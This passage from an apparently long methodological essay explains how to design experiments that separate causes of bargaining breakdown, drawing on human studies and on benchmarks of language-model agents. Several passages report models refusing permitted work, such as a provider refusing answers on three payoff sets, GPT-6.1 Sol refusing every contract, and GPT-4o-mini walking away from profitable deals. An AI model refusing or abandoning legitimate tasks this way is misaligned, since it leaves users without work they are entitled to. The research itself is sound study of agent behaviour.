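When every pair had to hold the toss, it prevented about half of the fights without any enforcement. But each student played 30 rounds with the same partner, so the loser had a reason to accept the result: the partner might accept a loss in a later round. A pair that always accepted the result of a free toss would average 50 francs each per round, twice the equilibrium value of fighting. People often cooperate in such repeated games until near the end, although in theory selfish players shouldn't cooperate at all when everyone knows which round is the last. Kimbrough and colleagues left the final round out of their analysis because behaviour changed there.

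These results don't refute Powell, since the repeated relationship may have supplied the commitment that the rules left out. The running example excludes that possibility by starting each game with fresh copies of the agents. If the agents remembered earlier games, an experimenter could attribute to the lottery an effect that came from their relationship.

The five-franc fee shows why it matters whether an experimenter counts fights over all rounds or only those with a toss. Students who paid the fee were more likely to accept the result, and Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying signalled a willingness to cooperate. An experimenter who counted only the rounds with a toss would have ranked this version best, but so few pairs paid that it had the most fights overall. A high rate of fighting doesn't always mean a large loss, though. Five pairs in this version fought in every round the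 researchers analysed, but spent so little on fighting that together they earned more than 90 francs a round, which is more than they could have earned by paying for the toss and accepting the result.

### Side payments between strangers

*Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) came closer to a one-off dispute by giving students a new, randomly chosen partner in each of 30 rounds. The prize was worth 60 points, and the contest worked as in the coin-toss experiment, so each player's expected gain from fighting was 15 points in equilibrium. In two of the three versions, one player could first offer the other a payment to give up the prize. Accepting a binding payment ended the dispute, but a player who accepted a non-binding one could keep it and fight anyway.

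| | No payments | Non-binding payments | Binding payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted joint payoff | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Actual joint payoff | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |
| Pairs that avoided a fight | None | 14% | 68% |

Deals without enforcement therefore prevented few fights among strangers. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap between 14% and 54% to repeated play. For example, one used a coin toss, while the other used a payment that the recipient could keep and still fight. Still, the low figure among strangers is closer to what Powell's argument implies. Non-binding payments did raise the joint payoff, but Kimbrough and Sheremeta attribute 61% of the gain to lower spending on the fights that still happened and 39% to avoided fights.

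Binding payments didn't end the fighting either, because recipients turned down 32.5% of the offers. The average rejected offer was 23.3 points, well above the 15 points a fight was worth in theory and the 3.5 it was worth in practice. Offers averaged 26.2 points, fairly close to an even split. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some recipients enjoyed winning for its own sake and that others resented unequal offers. Students who made low offers as proposers also tended to reject more offers as recipients, so some may have preferred to fight.

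These refusals affect how an experimenter should interpret the results of the divisibility switch. While the prize is indivisible, A has no acceptable offer to make. Once the rules allow payments, A can make an offer that is worth accepting but that B still resents. If the breakdown rate fell from 100% to 32%, indivisibility could still have been a cause of the remaining fights before the switch, because allowing payments could have removed that cause and introduced another, as disclosure sometimes does.

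### When the payment changes hands

The timing of the payment determines which side has to trust the other, and with the right timing neither side has to. In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's non-binding version, the recipient could cheat because it got the payment first, while in the running example A can cheat because it pays last.

Suppose that A knows B's cost and enforcement is off, but A can pay B when B gives up its early chance to fight, and again at the end. A low-cost B needs 45 points in total, and A can pay 40 of them early. After the shift, B would still fight unless it got another 5, so A has good reason to pay those too. A high-cost B gets 10 early and nothing later. No game breaks down, although A can still rewrite its terms. A gains nothing by doing so, because the early payments of 40 and 10 are exactly what it would have saved by breaking its promise.

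| When A pays B | Who could still cheat | Result for rational players with enforcement off |
|---|---|---|
| Before B decides whether to fight | B, by keeping the points and fighting | Every game breaks down |
| As B gives up the early fight, with any remainder at the end | Nobody | No game breaks down |
| At the end, with the prize | A, by cutting the payment | Every game breaks down |

The divisibility switch allows payments only at the end, because an early payment also solves the commitment problem. The early payment can be tested separately. If it prevents fights that a payment at the end does not, B probably distrusted A's promise.

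Early payments can't always replace enforcement, because A may not have enough points to make them. Powell works out the most that a party about to become stronger can credibly offer. It can hand over whatever it has now and promise whatever will be left later, after it takes what it could get by fighting at that point. In the running example, a late fight is worth 70 points to A, so A can credibly promise B at most 30 of the 100. If A has nothing to hand over early, the deal must fail whenever

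70 − 30 > 100 − (30 + B's value for fighting now).

The left side is the increase in what a fight is worth to A, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding an early fight. The surplus is 25 points with a low-cost B and 60 with a high-cost B. A low-cost B will therefore fight no matter which player sets the final terms. A high-cost B fights in the running example only because A sets the final terms and would leave it with nothing. If B set them, it would wait, because it could ask for up to 30 points and would get only 10 by fighting at once. The same player must therefore set the final terms in every cell.

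### Contracts and mediators among AI agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the closest comparison with AI agents, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in four social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if nobody does. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Without any further rules, the newer models almost always defected.

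The researchers then added several mechanisms, including contracts and mediation. A contract transfers points between the players depending on what they do. If a defector must give the other player 2 points, defecting alone yields 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. A mediator chooses for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone has seen, and transfers no points. The plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate then get 2 points each, and a player who tries to exploit the arrangement gets at most 1.

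Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator's plan, the players voted, and the software applied the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues scored the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replace the others.

| | Equal mix of the six models | After successful models spread |
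|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Mediation provides enforcement without payments, while contracts provide both, as the points contract did in Wyse and colleagues' trading game. The difference of 0.106 between mediation and contracts may not be the effect of adding payments, because the margins that Tewolde and colleagues report, 0.082 for mediation and 0.037 for contracts, overlap. They trace the difference to two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o scored 0.243 with mediation and 0.450 with contracts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with contracts, scoring 0.557 compared with 0.863 with mediation, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too generous. Once the more successful models had spread, the two mechanisms did equally well.

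Isolating the effect of payments would also require a version with payments but no enforcement. Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment included something similar, non-binding payments that let recipients keep the points and still fight, but it used human players and a different game.

A bigger limitation is that none of these dilemmas involves an indivisible prize. In a social dilemma, an outcome that is good for everyone already exists, and the players only need a way to hold one another to it. Enforcement alone is enough for that, and any payments in a contract can just be fines. In the running example, enforcement alone prevents no fights, because without payments or a lottery there is no outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. The high scores for mediation suggest that capable agents can use enforcement when a good outcome is available, but they don't show whether agents would find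 the right compensation for giving up a prize. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that payments are often impractical, for example when an item means much more to its owner than to anyone else.

Tewolde and colleagues' results suggest that payments can confuse weaker models. They also tested the stag hunt, where cooperating is already each player's best choice if the other cooperates. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve this game for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The team suspects that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models.

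The running example could have the same problem, because choosing a payment is harder than choosing between "A" and "B". The offer form can include a payment field in every cell, fixed at zero when the switch is off, but A's decision is still harder when the switch is on. To check whether that matters, the experimenter can run a separate batch in which the program makes the correct offer of 45 or 10 points in A's place. If B accepts those offers but often fights after A's own offers, A is probably choosing the wrong amount.

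## Combining the three switches

In the running example, revealing B's cost, enforcing A's offer and allowing side payments can each prevent fights, but whether they do depends on how the other two switches are set. Three switches make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Rational players would produce these results:

| Information | Enforcement | Divisibility | Games that break down | Average points wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
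| Off | Off | Off | 100% | 46 |
| On | Off | Off | 100% | 46 |
| Off | On | Off | 100% | 46 |
| Off | Off | On | 100% | 46 |
| On | On | Off | 100% | 46 |
| On | Off | On | 100% | 46 |
| Off | On | On | 40% | 10 |
| On | On | On | 0% | 0 |

With enforcement and divisibility both on, 60% of games end in a deal even though A has to guess B's cost. Revealing the cost prevents the remaining fights. If either enforcement or divisibility is off, every game breaks down.

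### Adding one switch can hide every cause

Turning on one switch at a time from the baseline hides the effect of each switch, because the remaining problems still stop the deal. An experimenter who does this will see only the first four rows of the table, where every game breaks down, and could conclude, wrongly in each case, that private information, commitment problems and indivisibility are harmless. With enforcement alone, for example, B can trust A's offer, but indivisibility still leaves A with nothing to offer that B would accept.

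Starting with all three switches on and turning off only one at a time avoids this problem. Breakdowns rise from 0% to 40% without disclosure, to 100% without enforcement and to 100% without payments or lotteries. Each obstacle can therefore cause fights on its own.

Adding a switch to the baseline still helps in choosing a remedy. A company that can afford only an enforcement system needs to know that the system would prevent no fights while the prize stays indivisible. But that result doesn't show that the agents had no commitment problem.

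Real agents probably won't fail in every baseline game, and a little trust can make the results of adding one switch even more misleading. Suppose that in 30% of games, B believes A will keep its word even when the rules let A break it. In the baseline, A can exploit this by offering B the whole prize and then claiming it after the shift. A high-cost B then gives in, because fighting late would cost it 30 points, while a low-cost B fights. Misplaced trust therefore prevents a fight in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of games, and the other 82% break down.

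If the experimenter turns on enforcement alone, A can no longer make this false promise. A binding offer of the prize would leave A with nothing, so A claims the prize from the start and B always fights. If the experimenter instead turns on payments alone, A promises a generous payment, B trusts A and waits, and A then cuts the payment to 5 points, which B accepts.

| Switch | Breakdowns if only this switch is on (baseline 82%) | Breakdowns if only this switch is off (all on 0%) |
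|---|---|---|
| Information | 82% | 40% |
| Enforcement | 100% | 70% |
| Divisibility | 70% | 100% |

The right-hand column shows all three obstacles, but a reader who looked only at the middle column would conclude that enforcement causes fights and that private information doesn't matter.

### Dividing the credit

With rational players, the three switches together cut the breakdown rate by 100 percentage points. The reduction attributed to each switch depends on the order in which the experimenter turns them on.

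| Order | Information | Enforcement | Divisibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, enforcement, divisibility | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Information, divisibility, enforcement | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Enforcement, information, divisibility | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Enforcement, divisibility, information | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Divisibility, information, enforcement | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Divisibility, enforcement, information | 40 | 60 | 0 |
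| **Average** | **13.3** | **43.3** | **43.3** |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. Each switch's share is the fall in breakdowns when it is turned on, averaged over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the total effect (here 100, apart from rounding), and two switches that always have the same effect get the same share.

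The Shapley division is a reasonable summary, but it should appear beside the table of cells, not replace it, because very different tables can produce the same three numbers. In a game where enforcement always cut breakdowns by 43.3 points, divisibility by 43.3 and information by 13.3, whatever the other settings, the shares would be identical to those above. Adding only enforcement would prevent 43% of breakdowns in that game but none in the running example.

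The shares can also hide harm. In the version where B trusts A in 30% of games, enforcement gets 19.3 of the 82 points, although turning it on alone raises the breakdown rate by 18 points. The shares also depend on what the experimenter measures. With rational players, information accounts for 13% of the fall in breakdowns but only 7% of the fall in wasted points (3.3 out of 46), because the fights it prevents waste fewer points than the others.

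### Which cells to run on a small budget

The Shapley division requires all eight cells. If running all eight is impractical, the best five to run are the baseline, the cell with all three switches on, and the three cells with one switch off.

The baseline shows how often bargaining fails, and the cell with all three switches on shows how many of those failures the switches can remove together. These two cells should come first, because if their breakdown rates are about the same, there is little point in asking which switch reduced breakdowns. The other three cells then show whether each obstacle causes breakdowns by itself.

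This plan can miss obstacles that cause failures only in combination. Suppose an agent walks away only when it is unsure of the other side's value and also can't rely on the other side's promises. Either disclosure or enforcement would be enough to get a deal, so turning off just one of them does no harm. Breakdowns would be frequent in the baseline and almost absent from the other four cells. If that pattern appears, the experimenter should run the remaining three cells, which have only one switch on, to find out which switches are enough.

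Those three cells can't be filled in by assumption, because disclosure and enforcement each sometimes cause breakdowns. Even if every game breaks down with information and enforcement both on, some might not break down with only one of them on.

### Two switches crossed in one experiment

Crossing switches means running every combination of their settings. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek, 2013) crossed information and enforcement in an experiment with 70 Harvard students. A journal version, *Rationalist Experiments on War*, followed in 2015. The experiment is a good model for a larger study.

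Two players bargained over a prize of 10 points, which they could split in whole points, so the divisibility switch was effectively on throughout. In the first stage, A demanded a share and B agreed or went to war. In the second stage, A confirmed its demand, and B again agreed or went to war. War gave each player 5 points in the first stage, but 7 to A and 3 to B in the second. War in either stage also cost each player 2 points.

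With enforcement, A couldn't change its demand in the second stage. Without it, a rational A would raise its demand to 9, because B would get only 3 − 2 = 1 point from a late war. B should therefore fight in the first stage, which would give it 5 − 2 = 3 points. Quek kept the number of steps the same in both conditions by having A press a button to confirm its demand even when A couldn't change it.

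The information switch determined whether the players knew each other's cost of war. The table shows how often they went to war in the first ten rounds, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

| | Costs public | Costs private | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 17% (none) | 23% (some) | 20% |
| No enforcement | 63% (all) | 55% (all) | 59% |
| Both | 40% | 39% | |

Enforcement cut the rate of war from 59% to 20%, while private information made almost no difference overall.

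Quek also reversed the enforcement rule halfway through, so half the students played five rounds with enforcement and then five without, and the other half did the opposite. When enforcement ended, the rate of war rose from 22% in round 5 to 67% in round 6. When it began, the rate fell from 63% to 25%. These figures come from only 16 or 18 games per round, but each group's behaviour changed when its rule did, so a chance difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the results.

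The players' individual choices also fit a commitment problem. Without enforcement, 89% of wars started in the first stage, before A became stronger. When B did wait, A went back on its original terms 93% of the time, so B had good reason not to trust A. Enforcement also made war less common when the rules were changed to let B attack without waiting for A's demand. Under that rule, players went to war in 8% of games with enforcement and 73% of games without it.

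Some of the wars under enforcement probably came from the payoffs rather than from a remaining obstacle. A rational A would demand 7 and leave B with 3, exactly what B could get from war. In the first three rounds, between 67% and 100% of the failures under enforcement followed such offers. By rounds 8 to 10, the rate of war had fallen to 6% under enforcement, compared with 65% without it.

### Why private information seemed not to matter

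The overall comparison of 39% with 40% is a poor test of private information because half of the games had no enforcement. Rational players would fight in all of those games whether or not they knew each other's costs, so the commitment problem would hide any effect of information. The comparison also averages two opposite differences. With private costs, war was 6 percentage points more common under enforcement and 8 points less common without it, though neither difference was statistically significant.

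The games with enforcement are the better test, but even there the change in information was weak. Quek told students that the computer would assign each player a cost of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, according to the instructions in the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, but every player's cost was actually 2. Quek did this to keep costs the same in every condition, but it removed the low-cost players who would have started the wars that private information is supposed to cause.

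Suppose A believes that B's cost is equally likely to be any of the five values. Under enforcement, B fights if its cost is less than A's demand minus 5, and war is worth 3 points to A.

| A's demand | Costs at which B would fight | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 0 or 1 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 0, 1 or 2 | 5.0 |

A rational A demands 6 or 7, and a B whose cost is 2 accepts either, so the theory predicts no wars in this condition as Quek ran it. If the computer had actually drawn the costs, the theory would have predicted war in 20% of games after a demand of 6 and 40% after a demand of 7. Private costs could have made peace more likely, because an A that demands 6 leaves B one point more than it would get from war, while a fully informed A demands 7 and leaves B indifferent between accepting and fighting.

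The experiment gives strong evidence about enforcement but very little about private information. Quek limits the conclusion to the form of private information it tested and adds that the result doesn't necessarily disprove the model. But the thesis's summary table lists private information as having no experimental support, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that it doesn't cause conflict.

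In the running example, the program should therefore actually draw B's cost, so that about 40% of games have a low-cost B. Every cell should use the same list of draws, which keeps costs equal across cells, as in Quek's design, without removing the players who matter. The experimenter should then measure the effect of information by comparing the two cells where enforcement and divisibility are both on.

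### Studies with language models

Language-model experiments have tended to change one feature at a time. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, May 2026) reports 320 games in which agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by being attacked while peaceful, and both did better if neither attacked than if both did. Any attack ended the game. In the baseline, two agents played without messages and did not know how long the game would last.

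Conflict broke out in 65% of baseline games. Adding a third agent raised the rate to 81.3%, and telling the agents that there would be exactly ten periods raised it to 100%. Letting them exchange non-binding messages lowered it to 42.5%. The models differed greatly, as the rates implied by Chupilkin's figures show:

| Model | Baseline | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% |
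| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet never attacked in the baseline, so messages had no conflicts to prevent.

The timing of the attacks suggests that the messages themselves can't explain most of the improvement. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, but 51 of the 52 baseline conflicts and 33 of the 34 conflicts with messages began in the first. The agents may instead have expected communication to help later, or the mention of a message channel may have made cooperation seem more appropriate. A switch can change behaviour through its description in the prompt, so an experimenter should check whether the effect appears before the switch starts to operate.

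Each change altered the overall rate of conflict by itself, but changing one feature at a time can't show how the features combine. Every game with a known end led to conflict, and Chupilkin didn't test whether messages would have prevented any of it. If they wouldn't have, an experimenter who started with a known end as the baseline would have found messages useless.

None of Chupilkin's changes matches a switch in the running example, because the messages neither proved private facts nor bound anyone. He suggests later work on private information, shifting power, indivisible stakes and institutions that enforce commitments.

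Two short searches of recent preprints on 4 December 2026 found no study that used all three switches on AI agents, but they could have missed one. Part of the reason may be that researchers often consider only two causes of failure. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), for example, divides the causes of failed cooperation between self-interested agents into information problems and commitment problems. A researcher who starts from that list has no particular reason to vary divisibility.

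Parts of the table have counterparts in existing work. Erdogan and colleagues varied information in bargaining games where an accepted price was final, which is close to turning off only the information switch. Yao and colleagues varied enforcement while both sides knew the payoffs and could set any price. But results from different games can't be combined into one table, because the models, payoffs and baseline failure rates differ.

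### When one switch does another's work

The table of eight cells assumes that each switch removes only its own obstacle, but a flexible enforcement system can also remove the information obstacle. Suppose the program lets A attach conditions to its offer, such as "B gets 45 points if its cost is 5, and 10 points if its cost is 40". The program has access to B's cost, so it can carry out these terms without telling A the cost in advance. No game breaks down, and A averages 76 points, the same as with the information switch on.

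If the enforcement switch also solved the information problem, the breakdown rate with enforcement and divisibility on and information off would be 0% instead of 40%. The Shapley share of private information would fall from 13.3 to zero, with 50 each for enforcement and divisibility, and private information would wrongly seem harmless.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies agents that can make this kind of commitment themselves. Each agent submits a device, such as a computer program, that checks the other agent's device and then determines what its own agent does and discloses. Through its device, an agent can commit to revealing a private fact only if the other agent has committed to certain terms, and to withholding the fact and punishing the other agent otherwise.

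One of their examples shows why the condition matters. Country 1 offers to split a territory with country 2, which can accept or go to war. Country 2's army may be weak or strong, and it has a weak point in one of two places. If country 2 lets inspectors measure its army, they will also find the weak point. Suppose a strong country 2 wins a war with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.3. Suppose also that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 of the territory's value, and that an attack on the weak point would reduce country 2's payoff by another 0.15.

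Country 1 makes the low offer of 0.2, which only a weak opponent accepts, whenever it thinks the chance of a strong army is below

(0.6 − 0.3) / (0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6.

A strong country 2 then fights, which is worth 0.5 to it. If it allowed the inspection, country 1 would offer 0.5 but would also attack the weak point, leaving country 2 with 0.35, so country 2 prefers war to disclosure. The two countries can avoid the war if country 1 first commits to give a strong opponent 0.6 and to leave the weak point alone, and country 2 then allows the inspection. Against a strong opponent, country 1 would keep 0.4, compared with 0.3 from war.

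DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional commitments of this kind make efficient outcomes possible in equilibrium even when agents start with private information. Each agent must get at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it for refusing to take part. The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit no longer applies, because the agents verify one another's private facts and don't need an incentive to report them truthfully. But the same commitments also support inefficient outcomes, so the theorem shows only that agents could settle on an efficient one.

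For this result, the agents need a way to prove their private facts as well as the ability to commit. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that the systems of the time could not reach the necessary degree of transparency and commitment. In an experiment, however, a researcher can easily provide it by accident, because the program that runs the game already stores every value and can apply any terms.

Even without conditional commitments, letting agents prove private facts can turn on the information switch. If B could show A its true cost in the running example, a low-cost B would do so as long as the better offer gained it at least a point. A would then take silence as a sign of a high cost. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this unraveling, and it would remove the private information from every cell, even those set to include it.

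Disclosure can also replace enforcement. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe earlier work by Moshe Tennenholtz on a prisoner's dilemma played by programs that can read each other's code. A program can safely cooperate if it does so only with an exact copy of itself, because the other side can't change its behaviour without changing its code. Similarly, if A were played by a fixed program that never rewrote an offer, and B could read that program, B wouldn't need enforcement. The information switch should therefore reveal B's cost and nothing about how either agent will decide.

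The offer form in the running example should accept a single payment or a single set of odds, with no conditions. The experimenter can also check the results for leaks. With information off, A should offer about the same on average to low-cost and high-cost opponents. If A offers more to the low-cost ones, it is learning B's cost from somewhere.

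## Reading the breakdowns that survive all three switches

Rational players would never fight with all three switches on, because the experimenter has removed every obstacle to agreement in Fearon's account. If real agents still fight, hostility is one possible explanation, but several others also fit.

Suppose, as before, that a high-cost B fights one time in five when A offers it 10 points, so 12% of all games break down. B may fight because it wants to hurt A, which loses 60 points on average when they fight. It may have forgotten to subtract its own cost of 40, and so valued the fight at 50 points instead of 10. It may consider a 90–10 split unfair. It may like the gamble, since the fight gives it 60 points if it wins and −40 if it loses. Or it may doubt that the program will really give it the 10 points.

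Some failures don't reflect a decision by the agent. When Yao and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 96 sets of payoffs, the model's provider returned a refusal instead of an answer for three of them. The experimenter should count such cases separately before trying to explain the rest.

An offer of exactly 10 points is also a poor test for hostility. B gets 10 points on average whether it accepts or fights, so an indifferent agent might fight for no reason. The experimenter should instead look at fights after better offers and record how much B gave up and how much A lost.

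Bad offers from A need a different explanation. If A offers a high-cost B only 5 points, B fights and gets 10, the same as A's best offer would have given it. A loses 60 points without making B any worse off, so spite is an unlikely motive. A probably miscalculated, gambled that B would give in, or misunderstood the rules.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The easiest test is to ask fresh copies of B three questions: what a fight is worth to B on average, what B gets if it waits, and how likely the program is to pay. A wrong value for the fight suggests incompetence, and a low probability of payment suggests disbelief. In the contract games that Yao and colleagues ran, every agent answered its comprehension question correctly. Buyers also put the chance that the seller would adapt the machine at 0.99 on average under the strict option, and at 0.05 or less under each of the other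 rules. Sellers behaved as the buyers expected, so wrong forecasts can't explain the buyers' choices. But correct answers alone don't rule out incompetence.

The next test makes refusing worse for B whatever happens. If the program offers a high-cost B 61 points, B should accept even if it is certain to win a fight, because winning yields only 100 − 40 = 60. A taste for gambling can't explain a refusal, and neither can unfair treatment, since A would keep only 39 points. Fighting would leave B 51 points worse off on average and A only 9, so to refuse in order to hurt A, B would have to value each point A lost at more than five of its own. A refusal therefore points to incompetence or disbelief.

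Two simpler choices test directly for hostility. In each, the program credits 60 points to B and 40 to A, then lets B give up 1 point. In one version this has no further effect, and in the other it also takes 20 points from A. A confused agent should give up the point about equally often in both versions, while a hostile one should do so more often when A loses points. A wish for equality gives B no reason to take points from A, because B is already ahead.

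The experimenter can also replace A with a script that offers a high-cost B 15 points in every game. Half of the copies of B read that A is an agent acting for a company, and the other half read that A is a program whose points nobody will receive. In the second version, a hostile B has nobody to hurt, and a B that cares about fairness has less reason to object. Mistakes, a taste for risk and doubts about payment should cause as many fights in the second version as in the first.

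| Why B fights | Questions about the rules | Offer of 61 points | A's points go to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Often wrong | Sometimes refuses | Still fights |
| Fairness demands | Right | Accepts | Fights less |
| Taste for risk | Right | Accepts | Still fights |
| Disbelief in the rules | Doubts the payment | Sometimes refuses | Still fights |
| Hostile preferences | Right | Accepts, unless extremely hostile | Fights less |

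Another test is a one-sided probe, which asks one agent to make a single decision without playing the rest of the game. Yao and colleagues used one when they asked fresh buyers what they would pay for an adapted machine. In the running example, many fresh copies of B could each respond to one offer between 0 and 60 points, to find the lowest offer B usually accepts. The experimenter can then repeat the probe with the average value of a fight printed in the prompt. If B then accepts lower offers, arithmetic was part of the problem. A third version removes chance, so that a fight always gives B 10 points and A 30. If B accepts lower offers only in this version, B probably liked the gamble.

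The last test varies what a fight costs each side. Suppose a hostile B counts every point that A loses as half a point gained. It accepts an offer of s points if

s − 0.5(100 − s) ≥ 10 − 0.5 × 30,

which means that s must be at least 30. If fighting costs A nothing, A gets 50 points from a fight rather than 30, and B accepts 23, because fighting has become a weaker way to hurt A. The table compares this B with five others. The gambler treats a fight as worth 15 points more than its average, and the doubter thinks there is only a 25% chance that the program will pay.

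| Lowest offer B accepts | Fight costs A 20 and B 40 | A's cost falls to 0 | B's cost rises to 60 | B's chance of winning falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and selfish | 10 | 10 | Any | Any |
| Forgets its own cost | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Insists on an even split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Likes the gamble | 25 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Doubts the payment | 40 | 40 | Any | Any |
| Hostile | 30 | 23 | 17 | 20 |

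Only the hostile B responds to a change in A's cost alone. The B that forgets its cost and the B that wants an even split behave identically until the odds change, so an experimenter who tested only one set of numbers could mistake forgetting the cost for a preference for fairness.

A concern for fairness can also look more like hostility. Some agents may dislike earning less than the other side without insisting on an even split. If B is such an agent, it will accept less when A loses less by fighting, as a hostile agent would, because a fight would then leave B further behind. The choice in which B is already ahead and can give up a point to hurt A separates the two motives, because only a hostile B has a reason to do it.

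### What a scripted counterpart reveals

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) introduced *TERMS-Bench* and used it to test 13 language models as buyers and sellers. Each model bargained over a single price in 1,800 games against a program. The program's limit price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden from the model. The program followed a fixed rule with some randomness to accept, walk away or make a new offer. Another language model put these moves into words but couldn't change them. In two-thirds of the games, there was a price that suited both sides.

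Every model faced the same program in the same games, so differences in results come from the models. Zhang and colleagues could also calculate the best possible play against the program by working backwards from the last round. To find out why a model fell short of it, they compared three versions of the game:

| What the model knew | What the improvement over the previous row measures |
|---|---|
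| Only the program's prices and messages | |
| The correct probabilities for the hidden traits, given the play so far | The cost of poor inference |
| The actual traits | The cost of uncertainty |

Any gap between the model's play in the last version and the best possible play is a failure of "control", meaning the model knew the relevant facts but still chose badly.

The deal rate hid most of the differences between models. Twelve of the 13 reached a deal in at least 95% of the games where one was possible, but they earned very different shares of the surplus.

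| Player | Deals, where one was possible | Share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| Fixed rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 38.7% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, missed almost half of the possible deals and earned less than a one-line rule did. In one game it was a seller that could accept anything above 30.9, facing a buyer that would pay up to 51.6. It opened at 90, received one counter-offer and ended the negotiation, saying it could not go below its "minimum threshold". Anyone who read only the transcript might have called it stubborn or hostile.

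Comparing the versions rules out missing information as the main cause. Giving GPT-4o-mini the correct probabilities slightly reduced its earnings, and control accounted for 98% of its shortfall. But control is whatever remains after the other two causes, so it could include a dislike of the other side as well as poor reasoning. In a separate set of business scenarios, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of negotiations, yet 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. A hostile agent has no reason to accept deals that hurt itself and help the other side, so poor reasoning is the better explanation. It also better explains Claude Sonnet 5's attempts to accept loss-making prices in the bargaining games of Erdogan and colleagues.

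Stronger models fell short for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 did so mainly because of uncertainty, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so because of all three causes. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the program but earned only the ninth-highest share of the surplus, which is another reason not to rely on comprehension questions alone.

All 13 models also earned less when the program's messages gave real clues about its stance than when they gave few. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their play erratic. If A is scripted in the running example, it should therefore attach the same neutral sentence to every offer.

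A scripted counterpart can also show whether an agent misjudges how the other side will react. In one of their smaller studies, Yao and colleagues had buyers choose an investment and then name a price to a program that accepted any offer of $500 or more. The best possible result averaged $137,000. GPT-5.6 Luna fell short of it by $88,900 on average and Claude Haiku 5.5 by $31,800, mostly because they offered far more than necessary. When the prompt explained how the program would react, the shortfalls dropped to $37,200 and $5,100.

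Haiku stopped overpaying, so it had probably overpaid earlier because it failed to work out what the program would accept. Luna still overpaid by $33,800 on average. It may have planned badly or been reluctant to offer so little, and these games can't show which.

*TERMS-Bench* was not designed to detect hostility. Its program has no feelings and no owner who loses money, and it provokes agents only through the tone of its messages. An agent that plays well against it might still treat a live rival spitefully. The benchmark is most useful for finding agents whose refusals can be explained without hostility.

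### Following the payoffs or remembering the answer

An agent can also pass a competence test without understanding the game. Economics textbooks discuss hold-up, so a model might have learned that a strict option protects investment and adapted the machine for that reason. In the main games of Yao and colleagues, a model relying on that memory would have made the same choices as one that reasoned carefully.

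They therefore changed the numbers to reverse the best choice. In one new scenario, the option price was $10,000 and the unadapted machine was already worth $14,000 to the buyer. The buyer would purchase it anyway, so adapting it only added to the seller's costs. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted the machine. A seller would have adapted it if it had relied on remembering that "options protect investment", or had checked only whether the price exceeded the cost of adapting.

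In other scenarios, adapting the machine would win the sale but cost more than the option price. These scenarios were meant to catch sellers that checked only whether the price was higher than the unadapted machine's value to the buyer. This test was much weaker, because a contract that pays nothing gives nobody a reason to sign. Only nine of these games reached the investment decision, all with Claude Opus 5.5 as the seller, and it never adapted. GPT-6.1 Sol refused to sign every time, so nobody knows whether it would have made that mistake.

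The running example should also have a reversed version. If a high-cost B always accepts offers in the all-on cell, it may be responding to its payoffs or just being agreeable. Offers of 5 points would separate the two, because a rational high-cost B should refuse them. If B accepts 5 points as readily as 15, it isn't responding to its payoffs, and its low breakdown rate isn't evidence of competence.

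The other control removed the instruction to maximise profit. Yao and colleagues compared 1,152 games with and without that sentence, and it made no difference to the sellers' investment choices. However, even without the instruction, one of the two prompt wordings still hinted at that goal by describing the payoffs as profit.

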